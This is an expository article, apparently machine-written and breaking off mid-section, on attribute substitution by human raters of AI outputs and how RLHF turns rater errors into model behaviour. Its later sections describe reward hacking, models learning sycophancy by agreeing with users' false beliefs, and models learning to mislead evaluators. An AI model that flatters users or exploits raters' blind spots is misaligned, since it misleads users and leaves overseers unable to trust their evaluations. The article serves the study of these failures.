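# Attribute substitution and proxy judgments by human evaluators of AI

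## What attribute substitution is and how psychologists test for it

Attribute substitution occurs when a person who faces a hard question answers an easier, related one without noticing the switch. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed it in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002) as the common mechanism behind many errors of intuitive judgment. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train and evaluate language models partly on the judgments of raters, who score or compare the models' outputs. Suppose a rater has three minutes to decide whether a confident answer about a drug interaction is correct. Checking it against the pharmacology literature might take an hour, but the assertive tone is obvious after two sentences. The rater may score the tone while believing that the score reflects correctness.

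### The definition and its conditions

In that example, correctness is the target attribute, the quality the rater set out to judge, and assertiveness is the heuristic attribute, the related quality that came to mind more easily and took its place. Kahneman (2002), in the Nobel Prize lecture, illustrates this substitution with a question about what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Few people know the proportion, but many can tell at once whether examples of quick breakups come to mind, and they may base their answer on that instead.

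In 1974 Kahneman and Amos Tversky described three heuristics, or rules of thumb, for judging uncertain events. They compared them to judging distance by how blurred an object looks, which usually works but makes mountains seem too far away on a foggy day. They did not say what a heuristic was in general. The 2002 account explained heuristics by a single mechanism, attribute substitution, and applied it to judgments of any kind, so there is no finite list of heuristic attributes. This account excludes anchoring, in which a number that a person has just seen pulls their estimate towards it, because no second attribute replaces the first.

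Attribute substitution requires three conditions. The target attribute must be hard to access, unlike a person's own birthday, which they can simply recall. A related attribute must come readily to mind. Finally, the person must fail to catch the substitution through deliberate thought.

Some attributes come to mind easily because people assess them constantly and without effort. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, calls these "natural assessments", including size, loudness, similarity, surprisingness and whether a thing seems good or bad. Fluency, or how easily the mind takes something in, works in a similar way. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008), in *Heuristics Made Easy*, class the fluency heuristic with the shortcuts that rely on easily accessible information. A smoothly written answer gives a rater plenty of such information.

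Liking deserves particular suspicion because people can substitute it for almost any favourable judgment. Kahneman cites work by Melissa Finucane and colleagues in which people who liked a technology judged its costs low and its benefits high, especially under time pressure, although in real choices costs and benefits generally rise together. Even when a rating form has separate scales for accuracy, clarity and usefulness, a rater may therefore score all three from one overall impression.

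The immediate situation can also make an attribute come to mind more easily. Fritz Strack and colleagues asked college students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the previous month. The answers correlated at 0.12 when the happiness question came first and at 0.66 when the dating question came first. In Kahneman's interpretation, the dating question evoked a feeling about romantic life, which the students then reported as their happiness. Asking about style just before correctness on a rating form could plausibly lead evaluators to report their impression of style as a judgment of correctness.

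The remaining condition concerns how people monitor their intuitive judgments. Kahneman calls fast, effortless, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, effortful reasoning System 2. System 2 monitors what System 1 proposes, but only loosely. He usually illustrates this with a puzzle of Frederick's. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but nearly everyone reports a first impulse to say "10 cents", and 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. According to studies that Kahneman reviews, monitoring gets worse under time pressure and when a second task competes for attention. It improves with exposure to statistical thinking, but only when something in the situation brings the relevant rule to mind. A rater with a quota works under time pressure, and an expert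 rater may well know how to check an answer but not think to do it.

### The heuristic elicitation design

Mistakes alone do not show that people are substituting, because a wrong answer could also come from ignorance, carelessness or a different shortcut. Kahneman and Frederick prefer a test they call the heuristic elicitation design, in which one group judges the target attribute and a separate group judges the suspected heuristic attribute of the same objects. If the first group is substituting, its answers should match the second group's, even where a competent judgment of the target would give different answers.

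If resemblance and probability usually lead to the same answer, a close match between the two groups is weak evidence of substitution. For a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky therefore wrote a description of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., for which the two attributes would lead to different answers. It portrays an intelligent, orderly, uncreative man who writes mechanically, likes corny puns and has little feeling for other people. They wrote it to fit the stereotype of students in the fields with fewer students.

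Three groups took part. The first estimated base rates, meaning the share of all graduate students who were in each of nine fields. Its average estimates ranged from 20 percent for humanities and education to 3 percent for library science. The second group ranked the fields by how closely Tom W. resembled a typical student in each. The third, made up of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying them. The experimenters told this group that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom W. was in high school, based on personality tests of dubious validity.

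A forecaster who takes that warning seriously should mostly ignore the sketch and rely on the base rates. In the figures from Kahneman's lecture, resemblance and base rates correlated at −0.65, so sensible likelihood rankings should have correlated negatively with resemblance. Instead, the average rankings for likelihood and resemblance correlated at 0.97. The journal version gives these two correlations as −0.62 and 0.98. It also reports that judged likelihood correlated with base rates at −0.63, meaning that the psychologists in training tended to rank the less common fields as more likely.

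The second well-known case concerns Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared as a student about discrimination and social justice. Some respondents ranked eight descriptions of her present life by how well she resembled them, and others ranked the same descriptions by probability. The list included "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Of those ranking by resemblance, 85 percent put the longer description above "bank teller", which is reasonable because Linda does resemble a feminist bank teller more. Of those ranking by probability, 89 percent did the same, even though the longer description cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Across all eight descriptions, the two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.99.

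These correlations compare group averages, which can hide a good deal of disagreement between individuals. Kahneman points out that the responses were rankings, so if people had disagreed much, their average ranks would have clustered in the middle. The averages were widely spread, so he concludes that most respondents must have ranked the items in much the same order. That seems right for these two experiments, but the argument would not work for a study in which the average ratings barely differed.

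Psychologists have separate groups judge the two attributes because asking the same people about both can reveal what the experimenter is looking for. An experiment by Christopher Hsee, in which people priced sets of dinnerware, shows how much the format can matter. One set had 24 pieces in good condition. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, of which 7 were good and 9 broken. People who saw only one set offered $33 on average for the smaller and $23 for the larger, apparently judging by the typical piece. People who saw both sets avoided this error and consistently offered more for the larger one, which has seven extra good pieces.

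### Did respondents simply understand the question differently?

Respondents may not have substituted one attribute for another. "Likely" is a loose word in ordinary speech, and they may have taken the question about Linda to be about what sort of person she is. If so, they gave a good answer to the question as they understood it.

Kahneman concedes that people sometimes interpret one question as another. In one study, people's estimates of the chance that the home team would win a basketball game correlated at 0.99 with their ratings of the teams' relative strength, and he allows that reading the first question as the second is not unreasonable. But he thinks it highly unlikely that educated people have a concept of probability that coincides exactly with similarity. In his account, they understand the question but fail to notice that they are answering a different one, and when they notice,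 they revise the answer or drop it.

The last point makes the reply partly testable, because a person who really meant "resemblance" would have nothing to revise. Tversky and Kahneman tried a version of the Linda problem that showed only the two critical descriptions, side by side. The error rate fell sharply among statistically sophisticated respondents, who evidently already held the ordinary concept of probability and only needed a reminder to use it. The rate stayed high among statistically naive respondents, so the objection is harder to dismiss for them.

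Vague instructions also make it harder to tell whether raters of AI outputs are substituting an easier question. A rater who is asked to pick the "better" of two answers and picks the clearer one may have understood the task exactly as written. In that case the problem is in the instructions, and the developer could fix it with clearer wording. If the instructions say "correct" and the rater still goes by clarity, clearer wording will probably help less.

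### How much must the substitute explain?

Shah and Oppenheimer object instead that researchers have called too many things attribute substitution. They start from an idealised procedure, the weighted additive rule, in which a person finds every relevant cue, looks up its value, weights it by importance, adds up the results and compares the alternatives. Each step takes effort, and there are five ways to reduce it: examine fewer cues, use values that are easier to retrieve, simplify the weights, combine less information, or consider fewer alternatives. Attribute substitution falls under the second, but a biased judgment might come from any of the five.

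Psychologists require more evidence of substitution than a bias. If people have replaced a hard question with an easy one, the easy question should be demonstrably easier, and their answer to it should be the only cue they use. Some well-known claims don't meet this standard. For example, Benoît Monin found that people judge things they like to be more familiar, and explained that they substitute liking for familiarity. But liking accounts for only a modest amount of the variance in familiarity ratings, so something else must drive most of the judgment.

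Applied strictly, this standard would exclude some cases that Kahneman would count as substitution. In his account, people seldom notice that they have substituted one attribute for another. Those who do notice more often adjust their first impression than discard it, and they usually adjust it too little. A rater who starts from an answer's tone and only partly corrects for a factual error has still made a substitution, but tone alone will not explain that rater's scores. A rater who weighs tone and accuracy together from the start could produce the same scores. A modest correlation between ratings and length or assertiveness is therefore good evidence of bias but weak evidence of substitution. The near-perfect correlations for Tom W. and Linda are much harder to explain without substitution.

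### Do people sense the swap?

Kahneman describes substitution as silent, meaning that people feel confident in the easy answer and have little reason to doubt it. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) tested this in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*. They gave 248 undergraduates the bat-and-ball puzzle and a control version without the phrase that prompts the wrong answer. In the control, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, the magazine costs $2, and students had to work out the price of the banana. After each problem, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. Only 21 percent solved the standard puzzle, while 98 percent solved the control. Students who answered "10 cents" were significantly less confident in that answer than in their control answer.

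In *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Machalani, Gallant and colleagues (2020) repeated the study with 264 students at McGill University and found the same drop in confidence. About 50 percent solved the puzzle, a higher share than in the original study, possibly because some had seen one like it before. Students who solved it showed almost no drop in confidence, which counts against the explanation that the drop merely reflects the standard puzzle's more awkward wording.

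It is less clear than the titles suggest whether any of this concerns attribute substitution. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, which presents a rival model of judgment, attributes the answer "10 cents" to a wrong calculation done mindlessly, not to an intuitive quality replacing another. Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, report 59 studies of such puzzles with 72,310 participants. A summary by the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, notes their evidence that most people who answer "10 cents" subtract $1.00 from $1.10, often consciously. Frederick's later work therefore weakens a favourite example of attribute substitution. It also suggests that a vague unease does little to help people correct their answer, since nearly half of the online participants kept "10 cents" even after the experimenters told them it was wrong.

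### How a rater's choice reaches the model

A rater's mistake can affect an AI model, unlike a mistake about Linda, most directly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score to predict which one raters will choose. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

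The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two outputs. The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between them. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.73 when A scores one point higher. Fitting estimates the scores from raters' choices. If raters choose an assertive answer over an equally correct but hesitant one 73 times in 100, the best-fitting scores put the assertive answer about one point ahead.

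The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice. A rater who spent the three minutes checking the drug interaction and a rater who went by tone leave identical records if they pick the same answer. The side-by-side format doesn't solve the problem here as it did for Hsee's dinnerware, where anyone could count the good plates. Raters can easily see a difference in length or tone when two answers are on one screen, but a difference in correctness may be no easier to see than when each answer is shown alone.

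## How to test whether raters judge the intended quality

Because preference data do not record raters' reasons, it takes an experiment to detect attribute substitution. A developer can adapt the heuristic elicitation design and strengthen it with gold labels and specially rewritten answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the target attribute and obtain gold labels for it.
2. Have a separate group rate the suspected heuristic attribute.
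3. Produce versions of each answer that differ in the heuristic attribute but not in the target.
4. Have raters judge the target, and compare their errors across the versions.
5. Rule out other explanations for any difference.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment that followed most of these steps. Five language models wrote how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, and crowdworkers judged the results.

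### State the target and obtain gold labels

One group of raters marked whether each output contained any of seven kinds of error. For factual errors, the instructions were to disregard what the request said and look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. These raters therefore probably understood the question, but they may not have had time to answer it. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for all seven kinds of error.

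The researchers made the gold labels themselves by carefully checking 300 examples for each kind of error. They call the result a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate of the true error rates, since they also designed the experiment. A developer repeating the test could have experts who do not know the hypothesis finish the checking before anyone writes the different versions. For code or formal mathematics, a test suite or proof checker can supply the labels.

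### Have other people rate the substitute

A second group scored the overall quality of each output from 1 to 5, and a third scored its assertiveness and complexity. Nobody could join more than one group, because checking for errors could affect how people scored overall quality. When the researchers asked people who had just checked for errors to score overall quality as well, those scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list of errors.

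Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Neither correlation shows substitution, because the quality raters were free to use whatever criteria they thought important, and assertiveness may have been one of them. The assertiveness scale was also labelled "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was. An answer can be persuasive because it is right, so the assertiveness scores may partly reflect quality. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which concerns how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text, avoids this problem. Its judges compared two texts making the same claim and chose the one that communicated it more confidently, so the claim's truth could not favour either text.

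### Vary the substitute and hold the target fixed

Hosking and colleagues varied style with prompts that the raters never saw. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no style instruction, for a total of 1,500 outputs. The third group's ratings confirmed that the prompts changed the style as intended, although outputs in simple language also seemed less assertive.

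The prompts changed more than style. The cautious prompt raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, so the researchers left refusals out of the main comparison. Among the remaining outputs, they found factual errors in 12.5 percent of the hesitant ones and 24.6 percent of the assertive ones. The hesitant outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

A cleaner method is to start with a correct and an incorrect answer to each question and then reword both. When adding doubt, it is safer to put it in a separate sentence and leave the claim unchanged, because "the dose may be 500 mg" is arguably not false even when "the dose is 500 mg" is. Researchers can vary some cues without rewording. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logical accuracy of comments under labels that attributed them to a human, an AI or both.

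Unless researchers test which quality raters are judging, they can't tell what caused the raters' errors. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, had 81 people rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Without any added label or evidence display, fluent fabrications averaged 6.28 and true summaries 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers suggest that participants may have substituted fluency for truth, and one participant reported judging by how the text "was worded and flowed". But all the summaries were fluent, and people who were guessing would have produced the same averages. The topics also differed, since in this condition the true text was about quantum computing and the fabrications were about silk and matcha.

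### Compare the errors across versions

The comparison that matters is between the raters' verdicts and the gold labels within each version. These are the shares of outputs in which each group found factual errors in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues:

| Version | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
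| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Raters missed many errors in every version. Across the first three rows, from hesitant to assertive, the researchers found about twice as many errors, while the raters found less than a third as many. Carelessness alone would not make the two rates move in opposite directions. Complexity had little effect on the raters' factuality verdicts, so not every impressive style has this effect.

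If the researchers spread their 300 checks evenly, they examined about 60 outputs per version, and the rates for assertive and hesitant outputs rest on only about 15 and 7 faulty ones, respectively. Because the content could change with the tone, the assertive outputs may also have contained different errors that were harder to spot.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full design with raters of current models. The closest is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 5,151 people. Each participant saw one correct or incorrect chatbot reply about gardening, physics or medication. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or an added sentence. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence replies at 3.77 on average and low-confidence replies at 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect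 replies were also 3.77 and 3.62. Each difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the effects of confidence and correctness did not interact, so a confident wrong reply seemed about as accurate as an unconfident correct one.

This comparison is better controlled than the 2023 one and shows a much smaller effect. But it omits the separate group that rates the substitute, and its participants were members of the public looking at a single screenshot, not paid raters working through a queue.

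### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 50 wrong and 50 correct answers, writes an assertive and a hesitant version of each, and asks raters to pass the correct ones.

| | Assertive | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct answers passed | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 70% |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold labels. For the assertive versions, raters rejected 20 wrong answers and approved 45 correct ones, so 65 out of 100 verdicts were accurate. For the hesitant versions, they rejected 35 wrong answers and approved 35 correct ones, for a total of 70. The false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, doubles from 30 percent for the hesitant versions to 60 percent for the assertive ones. Accuracy drops by only five points because raters also approve more correct answers when they are assertive,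 which offsets most of the extra false approvals.

A measure from signal detection theory shows what has changed:

d′ = z(share of correct answers passed) − z(share of wrong answers passed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, and a higher d′ means that raters are better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 for the assertive versions and 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05 for the hesitant ones. These raters can tell correct answers from wrong ones about equally well in either style, but assertiveness makes them more likely to approve an answer.

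According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made their 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct.

The invented raters are therefore only partly substituting tone for correctness. If they went by tone alone, they would pass as many wrong assertive answers as correct assertive ones. Some raters might still go by tone alone while others check the answers properly, so the developer should look at each rater's results as well as the totals. The estimate is also imprecise because each cell has only fifty answers. If the verdicts are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 30-point difference in false approvals runs from about 11 to 49 points.

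### What routine checks miss

The checks developers usually run on raters would not reveal whether they judge the intended quality. Attention checks are too easy. In an earlier experiment on 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with one written for a different prompt, and raters scored the misplaced response lower more than 97 percent of the time. Measuring agreement is not enough either, because raters can agree when they all miss the same error. In the same experiment, raters agreed fairly well about factual errors, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

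Majority voting has the same weakness. Suppose three independent raters judge every answer in the invented example, each with the pass rates in the table. A majority would pass a wrong hesitant answer 22 percent of the time, down from 30, and a wrong assertive one 65 percent of the time, up from 60. With more raters, the second figure would approach 100 percent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the general point in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a paper about stress among raters, that averaging removes independent errors scattered around the right answer but not errors in the same direction. They propose that stress can cause such errors but have not yet tested this.

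Another routine check is to look for raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared scores that the same person gave to identical or very similar items in two datasets. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the dataset about harmful prompts, dropping the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. More consistent raters generally gave higher harm ratings.

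That is a large effect, but without gold labels it does not show that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable. A rater who always judges assertiveness will too. A conscientious rater who checks some answers more thoroughly than others may look less reliable, and a consistency filter would then remove the wrong person.

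When raters explain their choices, a plausible justification is poor evidence of how they actually chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to report the swap in 91 percent of 200 cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called "morning star" that mentioned the planet Venus. The page instead showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The result is not evidence of substitution, because people might have chosen carefully and then forgotten the text.

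The reward model's accuracy is no more reliable as a guide. Wu also trained reward models after reversing the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the preferences. Reversing 10 percent lowered accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 16 percent halved the average margin between preferred and rejected responses in the smaller model, and reversing 33 percent halved it in the larger one.

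The models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, by which point accuracy had dropped to chance. When Wu used the model trained on half-reversed labels to pick the best of more and more responses, its scores for the picks kept rising, but a reward model trained on clean labels scored them no higher.

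The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30 percent of comparisons with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30 percent with the widest left it largely intact. Raters seem most likely to fall back on an easier quality when a comparison is close, so substitution may cause errors where they do the most damage. It may also be even harder to detect than Wu's random reversals, because the same raters usually supply the held-out test comparisons. A reward model that has learned to favour assertiveness will predict those choices very well.

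### Rule out other explanations

Raters may favor the assertive version of an answer over the hesitant one, even in a well-controlled comparison, because they like assertive answers and not because they substitute assertiveness for correctness. To separate these explanations, researchers can ask some raters which answer they prefer and others which is correct, and use only the second group's verdicts as evidence of substitution.

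*Judging the Judges* (2026) examines the same question for automated judges, which are language models that rate other models' outputs. These judges tended to prefer answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Because formatting might make answers easier to read, two people also judged 30 of the same pairs. They favoured the formatted answer in 57 percent of their verdicts, give or take about 13 points. Four of the five automated judges favoured it 17 to 40 points more often than the two people did, and the paper calls such a preference bias because human readers do not share it. That definition won't work for human raters, whose judgments have to be checked against the instructions and the gold labels instead.

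Raters' general impression of a response may also affect every rating they give it. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters a response written for a different prompt, the raters correctly marked it as irrelevant. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the prompt. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that people evaluating chatbots often failed to distinguish between correctness, relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface features as the tasks grew denser.

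To separate the effect of overall impression from that of assertiveness, a developer can worsen the impression in some other way, such as with ugly formatting, and see whether correctness ratings fall as much as they do when the answer is less assertive. If they do, assertiveness has no special role. Kahneman would probably still call the result substitution, with liking as the heuristic attribute. The distinction matters because, if liking affects the ratings this way, raters would make the same mistake based on something else after the developer removed differences in tone.

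The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that raters are using tone sensibly. When someone cannot check an answer, confidence is useful evidence if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed how much depends on that condition. Their 210 participants read exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place, and judged whether the AI had picked the right one. The study varied the AI's messages but kept its moves the same.

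With the original messages, participants accepted 78 percent of wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. When the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt only about wrong moves, participants accepted 36 percent of wrong moves and still accepted 74 percent of right ones. Doubt based on the model's weak estimate of its uncertainty could do more harm than good. Participants responded to expressed doubt in both cases, and whether that was wise depended on how accurately the doubt identified wrong moves.

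The hidden prompts in the 2023 experiment broke any normal link between tone and knowledge, and the raters had no way of knowing this. A fairer test would tell raters that tone is random and make the answers easy to check. Raters who were using tone sensibly should then stop, while those who substitute tone for the intended quality without noticing may well continue. The experiment by Warren and colleagues hints at such substitution. Its physics question requires dividing a force of 4 newtons by a mass of 2 kilograms, yet the effect of confidence did not differ reliably between physics and the other topics. However, many participants may have forgotten the formula.

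Researchers can invoke attribute substitution without testing it against other explanations. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that classified pictures of railway trespassers as dangerous or not. To explain each decision, the researchers showed five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background, the AI was probably relying on the scenery, which should count against it. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could be a bad sign. Their average ratings were 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which is not a reliable difference.

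Citing Kahneman and Frederick, the researchers suggest that participants may have answered the easier question of whether the features in the pictures mattered to danger, instead of judging whether the AI was using the right ones. The experiment did not test this interpretation. No separate group rated how relevant the features were, so the participants' ratings cannot be compared with judgments of relevance. One result also fits the interpretation poorly. When the trespassers' distance from the track varied, participants preferred the AI whose pictures all had the same background, although people who judged only relevance should have ignored the background.

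## How training turns rater errors into model behaviour

A reward model learns what raters prefer, regardless of why they prefer it, so training can make a language model far more agreeable than the raters' choices would suggest.

### Goodhart's law

This problem has a precedent in economics. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, used the troubled results of a new approach that the UK's monetary authorities adopted in 1971 to illustrate general points. The Reserve Bank of Australia first published the paper in 1976. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote its central claim, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

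Attribute substitution distorts ratings, while Goodhart's law describes what happens when someone optimizes for them. Either problem can occur alone. If a developer uses ratings only to publish a quality score, substitution makes the score wrong even though nobody is optimizing for it. If raters make only random errors, the highest-rated outputs will still tend to be overrated.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this last effect regressional Goodhart. Suppose a rating is the sum of true quality and random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Outputs rated two points above the mean will then average only one point above the mean in true quality. Every imperfect measure has this effect, but it is fairly benign because choosing higher-rated outputs still improves quality.

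Extremal Goodhart, which is less benign, occurs when selection pushes outputs into a range where the relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, raters might compare hesitant answers with moderately confident ones, and, among those answers, the more confident ones might be more accurate. The reward model may then extend the trend to answers more confident than any the raters saw.

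In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy without changing whatever made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selection then favours longer answers that are no better. Similarly, rewarding a confident tone can produce confidence without the knowledge that made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an adversarial variant, in which an agent with different goals undermines the measure, but rater errors can shape a model without such an agent.

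The damage from optimization depends on the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal. A long tail, where huge discrepancies are not so rare, makes harm more likely. Developers should therefore examine the few outputs that raters overrate most, because strict selection will produce more like them.

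### Two gaps between correctness and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is true correctness, which untimed experts or a full set of tests can establish. The human reward is an individual rater's judgment, usually made under a time limit. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that judgment, typically a reward model's score.

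A model can raise its training reward without becoming more correct by exploiting cases where the reward model departs from the raters' judgments, or cases where the raters themselves are wrong. Errors that only the reward model makes are often easy to see. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizer that scored well on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries, a problem a developer would notice after reading a few of them.

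When raters judge an easier quality in place of correctness, their verdicts become less accurate, and a reward model trained on those verdicts learns the error. The language model is trained on the reward model's scores rather than directly on the verdicts, so an output that exploits the reward model may not convince a person. It is more likely to if the person and the reward model respond to the same easy quality. Reading a few outputs is then much less useful for catching the error, because whatever impressed the raters will probably impress the developer too.

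### How a slight preference grows

Raters can tell at once whether an answer agrees with the user, but checking whether the user is right takes work. A model trained on their choices can therefore learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens.

They start from a standard description of RLHF, in which training seeks high reward but pays a penalty for straying from the starting model. The ideal solution reweights that model's outputs:

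new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

Here r is the output's reward and β is the optimization pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. A behaviour becomes more common when the average of exp(β × r) is higher among outputs that show it than among other outputs. Roughly, this means the behaviour is over-represented among high-reward outputs.

Suppose that when a user states a false belief, raters prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 62 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this implies a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. If 30 percent of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief, the odds of agreement are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.49 × β).

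| Optimization pressure (β) | Share of outputs that are agreeable and wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 8 | 96% |

For example, a pressure of 2 multiplies the odds by 2.66, raising them to 1.14, a share of 53 percent. With enough pressure, the share approaches 100 percent rather than levelling off at 62 percent, the rate at which raters preferred agreement.

The share of outputs that are agreeable and wrong after training also depends on their share in the starting model. If that were only 1 percent, a pressure of 4 would raise it to about 7 percent.

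These figures assume that all agreeable answers earn the same reward and all correct answers earn the same lower one. When rewards vary within each group, a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. The following numbers illustrate a general example from Shapira and colleagues. Every agreeable answer scores 1, 99 percent of correct answers score 0, and the other 1 percent score 3. Starting again from 30 percent, the agreeable share rises to 49 percent at a pressure of 1, then falls to 39 percent at 2 and 1 percent at 4, as training concentrates on the few correct answers that score 3. If the exceptional answers were agreeable, strong pressure would instead increase the agreeable share. A lightly trained model can therefore be a poor guide to what more pressure will do.

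Agreeable answers can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correct answers, so win rates alone are not enough to predict whether training will increase agreement. Suppose 90 percent of agreeable answers beat a correct answer 60 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent are so bad that they win only 1 percent of the time. Agreeable answers then win 54 percent of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 below that of correct answers, because one lopsided loss affects the average more than several narrow wins. Light training would therefore reduce agreement.

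Developers can also optimise for reward without further training, by generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward. In the equal-reward example, this returns an agreeable wrong answer whenever the batch contains one, which happens 76 percent of the time with four outputs. Even a tiny reward gap would give the same result, because the selection depends only on how the outputs rank.

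### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding user pressure to trivia and other factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences.

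The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and this share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes. Corrective responses had the higher average reward on most prompts, so optimization should have made the model more truthful.

When researchers selected the best of several responses from a model, increasing the number of candidates raised sycophancy on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and lowered it on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

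The selection test supports the theory's main prediction, but the 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain. The two sets of instructions may have changed tone and length as well as agreement, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect an encouraging style. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and developers often use much larger ones.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the worked example, the penalty would be 0.49, equal to the gap, and the share of agreeable wrong answers would stay at 30 percent. They did not test the correction. To apply it, a developer would have to recognize both agreement and false beliefs during training, and a developer who could reliably recognize false beliefs would need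 raters much less to judge correctness.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

These experiments measured how models behave but did not measure how people judge the results. Wen and colleagues had human raters judge model outputs on two tasks with gold labels. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people working without time limits had established the right answer. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

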